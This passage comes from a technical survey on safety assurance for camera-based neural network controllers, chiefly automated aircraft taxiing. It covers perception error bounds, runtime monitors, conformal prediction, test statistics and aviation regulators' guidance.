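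*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* provides the clearest evidence on this premise. At each step, its method computes the set of states that could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car in front. The method was tested in CARLA on every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the controller used the true state, but 45 were unsafe when it used estimates from the cameras. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state had at some point been outside the computed set.

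These 12 failures depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the path | 15 | 12 |
| Simple geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

All three drove the same roads in the same weather with the same perception networks, so whether the bound holds seems to depend on where the controller takes the car. A bound measured with one controller may fail with another. It is unclear from the logs whether the car strayed before or after the bound was violated, because a car that has already strayed may record the unusual images that violate the bound. Either way, an engineer who designs a new controller from old error data has to measure the errors again with the new controller in the loop.

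### When no controller can succeed

Some perception error bounds are too large for any controller to tolerate. For example, the crosstrack estimate may be wrong by up to 2 m, even if the heading estimate is perfect. If one aircraft starts 2 m to the right of the centreline and another 2 m to the left, both parallel to it, the network's estimate could be 2 m too far left for the first and 2 m too far right for the second throughout the run. Both controllers would then receive the same estimates and give the same steering commands, so the aircraft would stay 4 m apart. At least one would therefore violate Boeing's requirement to be within 1.5 m of the centreline after ten seconds.

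The argument holds for any uniform bound above 1.5 m. Memory, filtering and more computation do not help, because the controller receives the same sequence of estimates in both cases. Boeing's TaxiNet has an average crosstrack error of 1.2 m, so a bound that covered all its errors would almost certainly exceed 1.5 m. Meeting the requirement would take better perception, another sensor, or evidence that large errors don't last.

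The conditions in the design methods can also fail when the task is possible. For the barrier function, a suitable command exists if ε is smaller than at least one of two ratios:

- the effect of the control on h, divided by L₃
- the change in h without control plus α(h), divided by L₁ + L₂

So either the control must act on h strongly enough to outweigh the uncertainty about its effect, or the system must be safe without control. The ratios also assume unlimited commands. For the braking car, the formula gives a command beyond full braking once the estimated distance minus ε falls below 25.2 m. Full braking may still be enough, because the true distance may be longer than that, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

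In practice, Dean, Taylor and colleagues let the filter violate the condition, with a large penalty, when no command satisfies it. The filter therefore always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

For linear systems, physical limits on G can make the design impossible. In the pole-balancing task of an earlier section, a controller that observes only the lower 70 per cent of the pole amplifies measurement noise by a factor of at least 3.9, so no linear controller can keep s·G below 1 if the perception error grows by more than about 0.26 m per metre.

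### Cost and reach compared with verification

| Method | Dynamics | What one image has to show | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust synthesis | linear | part of the state | staying near the training data, for unlimited time |
| Robust barrier function | nonlinear | the whole state | staying in the safe set, for unlimited time |
| Contraction-based planning | nonlinear | part of the state | one planned route |
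| VISION-SLS | nonlinear | part of the state, over several images | one planned route |

Verifying an existing controller takes far more computation than designing one around an error bound. The longest taxiing and braking proofs in the previous section each took more than 1,000 hours. VISION-SLS planned its parking-lot route in seconds, with a vision network far too large for those verifiers, because it uses only the error bound during planning. However, the taxiing and braking proofs cover a grid of starting states, while VISION-SLS has to compute a new plan for each route. It also needed 300,000 labelled images, or two million for the drone.

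Verification can find a network's dangerous inputs, and it applies to a controller that can't be changed. A design method can't show that an existing controller is unsafe, but its guarantee still holds after retraining if the new errors stay within the bound. The same is true of a contract derived from the requirement, whereas verification of the joined network must be redone.

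## Checking perception while the system runs

A controller designed for a bounded perception error is safe only while the error stays within the bound. A run-time guard is meant to detect when the error exceeds the bound, and then reject the estimate or start a fallback action.

A perception contract lists the estimates allowed at each true state, but it can't be used directly as a runtime guard. As Mitra and colleagues point out, checking an estimate against the contract requires the true state, which isn't available while the system runs. In the small example loop, the contract allows an error of 0.2 + 0.3|x|, where x is the true state. An estimate of 1 conforms if x is 0.8 and violates the contract if x is 0.5, and the controller can't distinguish the two cases.

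A guard has to rely on something the system can observe, such as values inside the network, earlier estimates, another sensor or the weather. Every guard sometimes rejects a good estimate, and each false alarm causes a delay or a stop.

### Rules over neuron values

Păsăreanu and colleagues guarded Boeing's TaxiNet with rules about its neurons' values as it processes an image. They ran the network on 5,554 labelled images and recorded the values of 160 neurons in its last three hidden layers. They marked an image as bad if the network's estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The tool Prophecy then fitted a decision tree that separates bad images from good ones by their neuron values, and each branch that contains only bad images gives a rule. One rule has eight conditions, such as a limit of −0.998 on one neuron, and covers 755 images. The guard uses the rules that cover many images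 and rejects any new image that satisfies one of them. This takes little extra computation because the network calculates the neuron values anyway.

The group tested the guard on the 11,108 images from which it had measured TaxiNet's error probabilities:

| | All images | Images that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Correct crosstrack bin | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading bin | 70.0% | 76.0% |
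| Average crosstrack error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9 degrees | 6.4 degrees |
| Right-pointing aircraft read as left-pointing | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Turned too far within nine moves | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Left the taxiway within nine moves | 7.1% | 4.1% |

The last two rows come from putting each set of error probabilities into the Markov-chain model of the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues show their own failure probabilities only as plots. The guard roughly halves the chance of failure, mainly because it catches most cases where TaxiNet mistakes right for left. If the trend continues, about 27 per cent of guarded runs fail within 29 moves, compared with nearly half of unguarded ones.

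The guard still lets many bad estimates through. The images it accepts have average errors above the 1 m and 5 degree limits that define a bad estimate. The guard rejects 34 per cent of the images with a wrong heading bin and 11 per cent of those with a correct one. Of the 1,983 rejected images, 840 had the correct heading bin, although some of those may have had a poor crosstrack estimate.

The modelled system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, every picture has the same 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, whatever happened to the one before. The chance of an abort is therefore 0.179¹⁰ per move, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the probability of aborting as very small.

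That figure depends on the pictures being independent. A second picture from nearly the same place, in the same light, will probably fail the same rule. If each rejection made the next one 80 per cent likely, the chance of an abort would be 2.4 per cent per move, and about a fifth of runs would abort within nine moves. Waiting longer between pictures makes them less alike, but the aircraft keeps rolling. At 5 m/s, it travels about 50 m over ten pictures taken a second apart, whereas in the model it doesn't move while the system repeats a reading.

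### Running a contract backwards

The running system can also use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate y, it computes every true state x at which the contract allows y. This set is the preimage of y. In the example loop with y = 1, x has to satisfy

|1 − x| ≤ 0.2 + 0.3|x|

which puts it between 0.62 and 1.71. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because the contract allows larger errors further from zero. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set, and the system can act on the whole set instead of on the estimate alone.

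The quadcopter that Sun and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, uses such a set, an ellipsoid that should contain the landing pad. If the ellipsoid fits in a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, the quadcopter flies to the pad and switches off its motors. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid, so that it can't hit the pad, and measures again. It landed inside the box in all ten trials. A version that always acted on its first estimate failed in nine of ten.

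This requires extra flying, and no proof shows that later measurements are better, so the quadcopter might keep searching until its battery runs out. The ellipsoids also depend on the camera's timing. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter, and the ellipsoids do not show when that delay changes. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the delay by letting more images queue in the camera's buffer, the share of ellipsoids that missed the pad rose in steps from 0.19 to 11.05 per cent.

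The paper also proves an upper limit on the miss rate, but the limit includes a term that grows with the network's size relative to its training data. The network has about 10,900 parameters and only 5,000 training examples, so the limit is unlikely to be informative, and the test flights are better evidence of the miss rate.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, an existing controller acts on the riskiest state in the preimage. The paper also proves that the corrected loop never leaves its invariant set if the network conforms to the contract. Sun and colleagues had no such theorem for a general control loop, but they tested on a real aircraft, whereas the newer paper's evidence comes only from a driving simulator.

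The preimages in that study come from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions. Each query draws new weights and gives a slightly different answer, and these answers together form the preimage. The training data were 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving. The theorem requires the preimage always to contain the true state, but on new scenarios it did so 91.2 per cent of the time, so the method could not make all the unsafe drives described in the previous section safe. In the nine drives that were already safe, the correction slowed the car by about 2.6 per cent on average.

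The theorem also requires that any command that keeps a risky state safe keeps every less risky state safe. Braking meets this condition, because a car that brakes hard enough to stop for an obstacle 20 m away also stops in time for one 30 m away. Steering may not meet it if risk is the distance from the lane centre, as in one of the paper's examples. A car at the left edge and a car at the right edge are then equally risky, but a turn that keeps one in the lane takes the other out of it. When the preimage contains positions on both sides, a command chosen for the riskiest one can therefore steer the car out of the lane.

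### Comparing estimates with each other

A guard can narrow the preimage by using earlier estimates. Suppose the example loop receives y = 1, so x is between 0.62 and 1.71. The controller subtracts half the estimate, which moves x to between 0.12 and 1.21. If the next estimate is −0.5, its preimage runs from −1 to −0.23. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one estimate violated the contract, and the guard can raise an alarm without access to the true state.

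This check can miss a constant error. If the estimate is always 0.7 too high, a system that starts at x = 0.3 drifts toward −0.7 as the estimate approaches zero. At every step, the new preimage overlaps the range predicted from the last one, so the system appears to be settling normally and the guard detects no fault.

If the starting state is known exactly, the estimate-only assumptions in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* can serve as monitors. In the taxi model, the starting state is known and each command has a fixed effect, so the estimates determine the commands, which determine the position. In the earlier example, where glare causes two right turns in a row, a monitor could calculate after the first turn that the aircraft points right and block the second.

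This catches a persistent error that the confusion matrices can't show. But a real aircraft doesn't move by exactly one bin at a time, so its calculated position becomes less certain as it rolls. Mitra and colleagues report that the group also used PRISM to measure how permissive the generated assumptions are, since a monitor that blocked most sequences would be safe but useless.

A network that reports more numbers than the state contains allows a check within a single picture. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find known points on a runway, such as its corners, and to predict the uncertainty of each one. Their check has four steps:

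1. Compute the aircraft's position and orientation that best fit all the points.
2. Calculate where the points should then appear in the picture.
3. Take the part of the mismatch that no small change of position or orientation could remove.
4. Divide it by the predicted uncertainties, square and add the results, and compare the total with the range expected by chance.

Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle to find a faulty satellite signal. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left over for the check. Three corners would give only six coordinates, with none left over. TaxiNet can't use this check either, because it outputs only p and θ.

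The check is useful because predicted uncertainty alone is unreliable on unfamiliar images, where a network can be confident and badly wrong. However, it can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the network mistakenly found all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the points would fit perfectly. The threshold also sets the false alarm rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a system processing ten images a second would reject a good one about every ten seconds. Valentin and colleagues evaluated the method on a dataset of runway images, not in flight.

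### Independent sensors and a fallback

Only another source of information can reveal an error that is consistent both over time and within each image. In *run-time assurance*, a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex component and switches to a verified backup when necessary. A technical standard from ASTM (2021) allows this method to replace or supplement the usual design-time assurance.

A group led by Darren Cofer at the aerospace company Collins built such a system for a taxiing network and presented it in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). It ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes its four monitors:

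| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the measured velocity to get the crosstrack error | preferred source |
| Conventional computer vision | finds the centreline by its edges and pattern | if GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial sensors | add up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier position | if both of the others are missing |
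| Network confidence | checks whether the picture resembles the training data | to resume after a temporary slowdown or halt |

A selector continually chooses the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then compares the aircraft's current position and projected stopping point with fixed limits and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The group generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they are correct.

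Cofer's slides describe a test of the system using networks that were deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and then ran at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and ran at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides give no rates of missed or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

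The monitors can also be wrong. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the inertial position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute, so it is accurate enough for a stop but not for a long taxi. The vision monitor needs to see the centreline, so glare or a runway crossing might disable both the monitor and the network. If the vision monitor then resets the GPS position to a wrong value, the preferred monitor will also be wrong. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

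Run-time assurance has also been tested in flight. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer reports a demonstration with a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Under the plan in his 2020 slides, the network would choose a manoeuvre from the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, not from camera images. The flight is therefore evidence that monitors and switching work on a real aircraft, but it is little evidence that they can detect camera errors.

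### How late an alarm may come

A backup action has to be safe without the sensor that has failed. An aircraft that can no longer trust its camera can straighten its wheels and brake, but it can't steer back to the centreline without another source of position data. It also shouldn't keep its last steering angle. With the wheels held at 8 degrees, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and needs 17.5 m to stop ends up 4.2 m to the side.

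The alarm has to come while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the system takes τ seconds to react, then straightens the wheels and brakes with deceleration a. If the position monitor may be wrong by ε metres, the aircraft is sure to stop on the taxiway only if

|p| + ε + (vτ + v²/(2a)) · sin θ ≤ 8 m

where p is the monitor's position and θ is the angle at which the aircraft points away from the line. With τ = 1 s, a = 1 m/s² and a perfect monitor, these are the greatest distances from the centreline at which an alarm is still in time:

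| Heading away from the line | At 5 m/s | At 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 6.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 10 degrees | 5.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 20 degrees | 2.0 m | 6.1 m |
| 30 degrees | too late even on the centreline | 5.2 m |

The worked run from the first section starts at 5 m and 10 degrees. This rule would halt it immediately, because the aircraft might stop 8.04 m from the centreline. With perfect estimates, the same aircraft never goes much beyond 6 m and returns to the centreline. A guard that guarantees a safe stop therefore has to interrupt some runs that would have gone well. Slowing down first avoids many of these stops, but braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s takes another 9.4 m at this deceleration, so the command to slow has to come even earlier.

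Repeated readings use up the time left to respond safely. The braking car from the previous section needs 25.2 m to stop from 20 m/s, so if the last trusted distance was 30 m, it has 0.24 seconds before it must brake. At 20 pictures a second, it can reject four pictures in a row, but not the ten that the taxi model allows.

Stopping may be unsafe. A stationary aircraft on an active runway is an obstacle, and an aircraft about to land can't stop, so it has to break off the approach and climb. It can do this without a view of the runway, but it needs enough height and speed. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter could wait and measure again because a motion-capture system in the laboratory tracked its position. Outdoors it would need another way to hold its position.

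### Monitors of operating conditions

A monitor can raise an alarm much earlier if it responds to the surroundings instead of to a bad estimate. As Mitra and colleagues describe, Torfah and colleagues learn such monitors from simulation. A Scenic program defines the conditions under which the system should be safe. Some of its variables, such as the exact positions of other vehicles, aren't available to the running system, so the monitor learns to predict from the measurable variables whether the system is within those conditions or about to leave them. The group demonstrated the method on automated driving, taxiing and landing.

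For TaxiNet, the time of day, the cloud cover and the distance along the runway would be useful inputs to a runtime monitor. Fremont and colleagues found failures in runs that started near a runway crossing, and GPS can show when a crossing is ahead. A warning 100 m before the crossing gives a taxiing aircraft 20 seconds to slow down or hand over to a pilot. A monitor that checks neuron values might react only after the centreline has disappeared from the camera image.

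Such a monitor will often be wrong about individual runs, because the same hour and cloud cover can produce both good and bad ones. False alarms also outnumber true ones when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of the failing runs and 2 per cent of the others. In 100,000 runs it would flag 95 failures and about 2,000 good runs, so more than 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. The monitor also accounts only for the conditions in the Scenic program. If the program leaves out wet tarmac, the monitor has no basis for raising an alarm when it rains.

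## Testing whether the result holds for real images

Nearly all the error limits, probability tables and image generators described so far come from simulated images, but a real runway has dirt, repairs and weather that no simulator reproduces exactly. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image generators only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee relates such a generator to the camera it replaces.

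### Widening the contract

A guarantee proved with simulated images can also hold for real ones if the network gives similar estimates for both. Suppose its estimates for real and simulated images of the same state never differ by more than δ. If the contract allows an error of up to r(x) on simulated images, the error on real images is at most r(x) + δ. An engineer can widen the contract's error bound to r(x) + δ and repeat the safety proof, which doesn't involve images.

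In the small example loop, x⁺ = x − 0.5y and the allowed error is 0.2 + 0.3|x|, so the state settles within 0.29 of zero. With δ = 0.3, the allowed error becomes 0.5 + 0.3|x|, and

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.5 + 0.3|x|) = 0.65|x| + 0.25

The final band is now 0.25/0.35, or 0.71, which exceeds the required 0.5. The system can actually stay that far from zero, because at x = 0.71 the widened contract allows an estimate of zero, and a controller that keeps receiving zero leaves the system where it is.

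For any δ, the final band is (0.2 + δ)/0.7, so the loop meets the requirement for δ up to 0.15. Engineers can work this out before collecting any real images. In the taxi loop, the error limits for the two estimates, B in metres and C in degrees, must satisfy B + 0.595C ≤ 1.47 to meet Boeing's strict 1.5 m requirement. If the errors on simulated images stay within 0.5 m and 1 degree, about 0.37 is left for the difference between simulated and real images. That allows, for example, an additional 0.1 m and 0.45 degrees of error.

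An engineer can extend Katz and colleagues' proof for generated images in the same way, by adding a margin to both ends of each cell's steering range. The engineer can then recompute the successor cells without rerunning the network verifier.

Measuring δ requires real images with a known true state, for example from precise positioning equipment, and a simulated image of each of those states. The same data could be used to measure the real errors directly, and these are often smaller than r(x) + δ. If the estimate is 0.2 too high on the simulated image and 0.1 too low on the real one, r(x) is 0.2, δ is 0.3 and their sum is 0.5, although the real error is only 0.1. Simulation is most useful when real labelled images are scarce, because it can show how the error varies over thousands of states, and the real images are then needed only to check the difference. Mitra and colleagues suggest research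 on combining a lot of simulated data with a little labelled real data in this way. However, the difference may depend on the state, so real images from the centreline are weak evidence about δ at the taxiway's edge.

### Counting images and counting runs

Testing on real images can give an upper limit on how often an error bound fails, though no finite test can prove that the bound always holds. If a tester fixes the bound, then collects 300 independent real images and finds no violations, the earlier 3/N rule puts the violation rate at no more than about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were higher, a test of this size would find no violations less than about 5 per cent of the time.

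A safety claim covers a whole run, and a run with 16 updates uses 16 images. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation during the run is at most the sum of the probabilities for each image. At 1 per cent per image, that sum is 16 per cent. A 30-second run at 20 images a second uses 600 images, so the bound is 600 per cent, which is too large to be informative.

If the tester instead collects 300 independent whole runs without a violation, the same calculation gives a violation probability of at most about 1 per cent per run, however many images a run contains and however the errors cluster within it. At 16 images per run, that is 4,800 images. Reaching the same bound from single images would also take about 4,800, but each would have to come from a separate occasion so that they were all independent.

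Independent runs are also hard to get. Suppose the tester makes 300 runs over 20 days, and the light on a given day determines whether the network stays within the bound. The test then has only 20 independent results, so the limit is 14 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent of runs.

The tester also has to fix the bound before looking at the data. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. If the tester widens the bound to include that run and then reports no violations in the same 300 runs, the calculation no longer applies.

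### Images from the states that the loop visits

The error rate measured on a separate test set applies only to images from the same distribution, and in a closed loop the controller affects which images the network receives. Suppose a test set covers all positions evenly, and 2 per cent of its images come from near the taxiway's edge. If the network violates its bound in a quarter of those images and nowhere else, the measured rate is 0.5 per cent. For an aircraft that drifts outwards and spends half its time near the edge, the rate would be 12.5 per cent.

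Runs with the same network and controller avoid this mismatch, but collecting them on a real aircraft is risky before anyone has shown that the controller is safe. If a safety pilot takes over whenever the aircraft strays, the data will leave out the states where the errors may be largest. Unless the tester counts each takeover as a violation, the result applies only to the aircraft with its safety pilot.

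### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing an error bound from held-out data so that it has a stated coverage, meaning the probability that a new error falls within it. The tester collects N errors that played no part in training and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the error at position

r = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With N = 99 errors and a coverage of 95 per cent, the bound is the 95th smallest error, so its rank r is 95. The method works because a new error is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they were collected carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution. The method assumes nothing else about the network or the shape of the error distribution. If r is larger than N, there is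 no finite bound, so a coverage of 95 per cent requires at least 19 errors and 99 per cent requires at least 99.

The stated coverage is an average over all the data sets the tester might have collected. The largest of 300 errors has an average coverage of 300/301, or 99.7 per cent, but for about one data set in 20 its coverage is below 99 per cent. This agrees with the calculation for 300 clean images.

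### Coverage for each estimate

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) built such a bound into a controller in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*. They simulated a small car driving down a 1.5 m wide corridor and turning a corner. A network estimates the car's position and heading from 64 noisy lidar distances. They computed a conformal bound on the network's error at each point in a grid of states, then took the largest bound and added a margin for states between grid points, which gave an overall bound of 0.34. The controller uses a robust barrier function, similar to the one Dean, Taylor and colleagues developed, to choose commands that are safe for every error within that bound.

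The coverage is only 75 per cent, and it applies to a single estimate. Over m updates, the guarantee falls to 0.75 to the power m, which is 1 per cent for m = 16. This assumes that the errors at different updates are independent. Without that assumption, the union bound gives no guarantee after four updates. The 75 per cent figure covers only the interval between two updates, although Mitra and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee of 75 per cent safety for the car.

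These intervals are very short because the car may keep a command only until its true state could be more than 0.35 from the last estimate. The error alone may be 0.34, so the formula requires a new estimate about every 7 milliseconds at the car's top speed. A 30-second run contains more than 4,000 updates, so the guaranteed probability of safety for a whole run is practically zero. Raising it to 95 per cent would take at least 80,000 calibration scans at each grid point, whereas Yang and colleagues used 12,500 in total.

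The controller was nevertheless safe in 93 of 100 simulated runs, compared with 16 of 100 for an ordinary barrier function. These runs are much better evidence of its safety than the theorem is.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to aircraft taxiing. For each image, the method gives a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A shield then uses that set to restrict the controller's actions. The probability again applies to each image. If it is 95 per cent and misses, where the set omits the true state, are independent, 77 per cent of runs with 29 moves would contain at least one miss, although a miss need not lead to an accident.

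### Coverage for each run

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, compute bounds that hold for a whole run. They use Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a grey image, and a second network controls the car using this estimate and the true speed. The method has five steps:

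1. Simulate 4,000 runs with the same perception network and controller that the proof is about, and keep half of them for testing.
2. Divide the track into M regions.
3. For each calibration run, record the largest error in each region.
4. In each region, compute the conformal bound on that largest error, with a coverage of 1 − 0.05/M.
5. Compute the reachable sets, with these bounds as the contract.

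Each of the seven regions has an error bound with 99.3 per cent coverage, so by the union bound the errors stay within their bounds throughout at least 95 per cent of runs. In those runs, the car stays inside the reachable sets. A union bound over the 90 time steps instead would need 99.94 per cent coverage at every step, and therefore at least 1,799 calibration runs.

The errors depend strongly on the car's position because Waite and colleagues blurred the images. The network was not trained on blurred images, but the bounds account for blur because the calibration images include it. The table compares the largest reachable set over 90 steps for several kinds of bound, in units of position on the track.

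| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions chosen by a search program | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The search used 500 of the 2,000 calibration runs to choose the regions, and the other 1,500 set the bounds. Using regions slows the computation because a reachable set that overlaps two of them has to be followed separately for each.

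Anyone with 1,500 complete runs could also count how many were unsafe. If none were, the failure rate would be below 0.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That is a far stronger result than 5 per cent, and it requires no model of the car. The reachable sets are mainly useful for knowing where the car can be at each moment, for instance to plan the movements of other vehicles around it.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extend the method to two-dimensional regions and to a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. They also let the coverage differ between regions, provided the total chance of a violation stays within the chosen limit. To save computation, they merge overlapping branches of the reachable set. In both case studies, the reachable sets were significantly smaller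 than with time-dependent bounds.

Waite and colleagues leave it to future work to find bounds that carry over to a different controller. One way to get such bounds is to score each calibration environment, such as a building, by the largest error from any position in it. The bound then holds on every route through a new building of the same kind, but each building counts as only one sample. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calibrates pretrained object detectors for robot navigation with a conformal method that is meant to remain valid when the detections change where the robot goes.

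### Coverage for each condition

A high coverage over all runs can hide a condition in which the network always fails:

| Coverage of 95 per cent | What holds | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | 95 of 100 images are within the bound | a violation in nearly every long run |
| Per run | 95 of 100 runs have no violation | a violation in every foggy run, if fewer than 5 in 100 runs are foggy |
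| Per condition | 95 of 100 runs have no violation in each listed condition | frequent violations in a condition that nobody listed |

Starting positions can matter in the same way. Waite and colleagues calibrated their bounds on runs that started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45 on the track, but the reachable sets in their comparison cover only starts between −0.51 and −0.49. This is a fifth of the range. If all the violations came from that fifth, a rate of 5 per cent overall would be 25 per cent there. (They also computed sets for the full range with their best method.)

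Engineers must test each condition separately to establish coverage in each one. Four times of day, three kinds of weather and five stretches of runway make 60 combinations. Establishing a limit of 1 per cent takes 300 clean runs per combination, or 18,000 in total. Fewer runs are enough if engineers have good reason to treat some combinations as equivalent. They can't assume this, because Fremont and colleagues found that clouds made TaxiNet perform worse in the morning and better in the afternoon.

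### From simulated to real data

Conformal prediction does not by itself extend a bound from simulation to reality, because simulated and real errors are not exchangeable. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) discusses robust versions that allow for a limited difference between the two distributions. For example, suppose that moving to real images changes the probability of any set of error values by at most 3 percentage points. A bound with 98 per cent coverage in simulation then covers at least 95 per cent of real errors. If the probabilities may differ by more than 5 points, even 100 per cent coverage in simulation cannot guarantee 95 per cent coverage of real errors. Establishing the 3-point limit still requires real data from the conditions in question.

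Leeman and colleagues recommend recalibrating the error bound of VISION-SLS, their route planner, when it is used in a new place, because the bound is most reliable near the images used to calibrate it. The network does not need retraining. In their simulated parking lot, using 1,500 calibration images instead of 500 did not raise coverage further. The recalibrated bound may be so large that the planner finds no safe route.

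Real data can also correct a model of the sensor. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with an ideal model of the surroundings and learns the sensor's noise from real measurements. For mild noise such as blur, it trains a generative model. For lidar pulses that bounce off a surface and never return properly, it trains a classifier to predict which rays are affected. The purely geometric lidar models in an earlier section omit these rays. A proof that uses the corrected model still depends on how accurately the noise was learned, and Mitra and colleagues report that the method's developers plan to add a bound on that modelling error.

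### Tests with real cameras and aircraft

Published closed-loop tests with real cameras have involved few runs. Leeman and colleagues' office robot, Sun and colleagues' quadcopter and the *FalconWing* aircraft made between three and ten runs each, far short of the 300 failure-free runs that would support a 1 per cent limit on the failure rate. Mitra and colleagues report that Scenic and VerifAI have also been used to evaluate a full-scale autonomous vehicle in simulation and on the road.

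Boeing (2025) reports testing automated taxiing on a single-engine Cessna Caravan, which taxied back and forth on a runway at NASA's Ames facility in California with largely hands-off pilots on board. The tests covered two systems. "Digital taxi" combines information from aircraft, ground vehicles and airspace control into one set of taxiing instructions, which the crew receives as text and maps. "Auto taxi" adds sensor data and steers the aircraft, while the pilots monitor it as they would an autopilot. Engineers in a trailer typed in air traffic control's instructions, and in some tests the crew carried them out by hand.

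Boeing does not name the sensors or mention TaxiNet, so these tests are not evidence about that network. They also provide little evidence about perception in general. The test site was so quiet that the team re-created normal airport activity digitally, and a camera on the aircraft would presumably have seen an almost empty runway. Boeing gave no error rates or counts of pilot takeovers. In June 2025 it was still analysing the data and said it might later test on a commercial jetliner.

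### What aviation regulators ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and give a quantified bound on how the network performs on new data. This bound is usually per image, so an applicant with a vision-based controller still needs an argument that leads from single images to whole runs. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

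In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it wants to start with low-risk uses. The roadmap contains no numerical test for a perception network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar way to certify AI systems in general. The framework needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The certificate holds relative to the world model, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want that model to express uncertainty instead of giving a single prediction. For a system that acts on camera images, the model also has to cover how the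 world produces those images. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or measurements accurate enough for the most serious threats. His objection applies to a taxiing aircraft too, but testers can answer it in practice by measuring the aircraft's true position and counting how often the real errors exceed the contract's bounds. The objection is much harder to answer for a general-purpose AI system, because its effects on the world can't be reduced to two measurable numbers.
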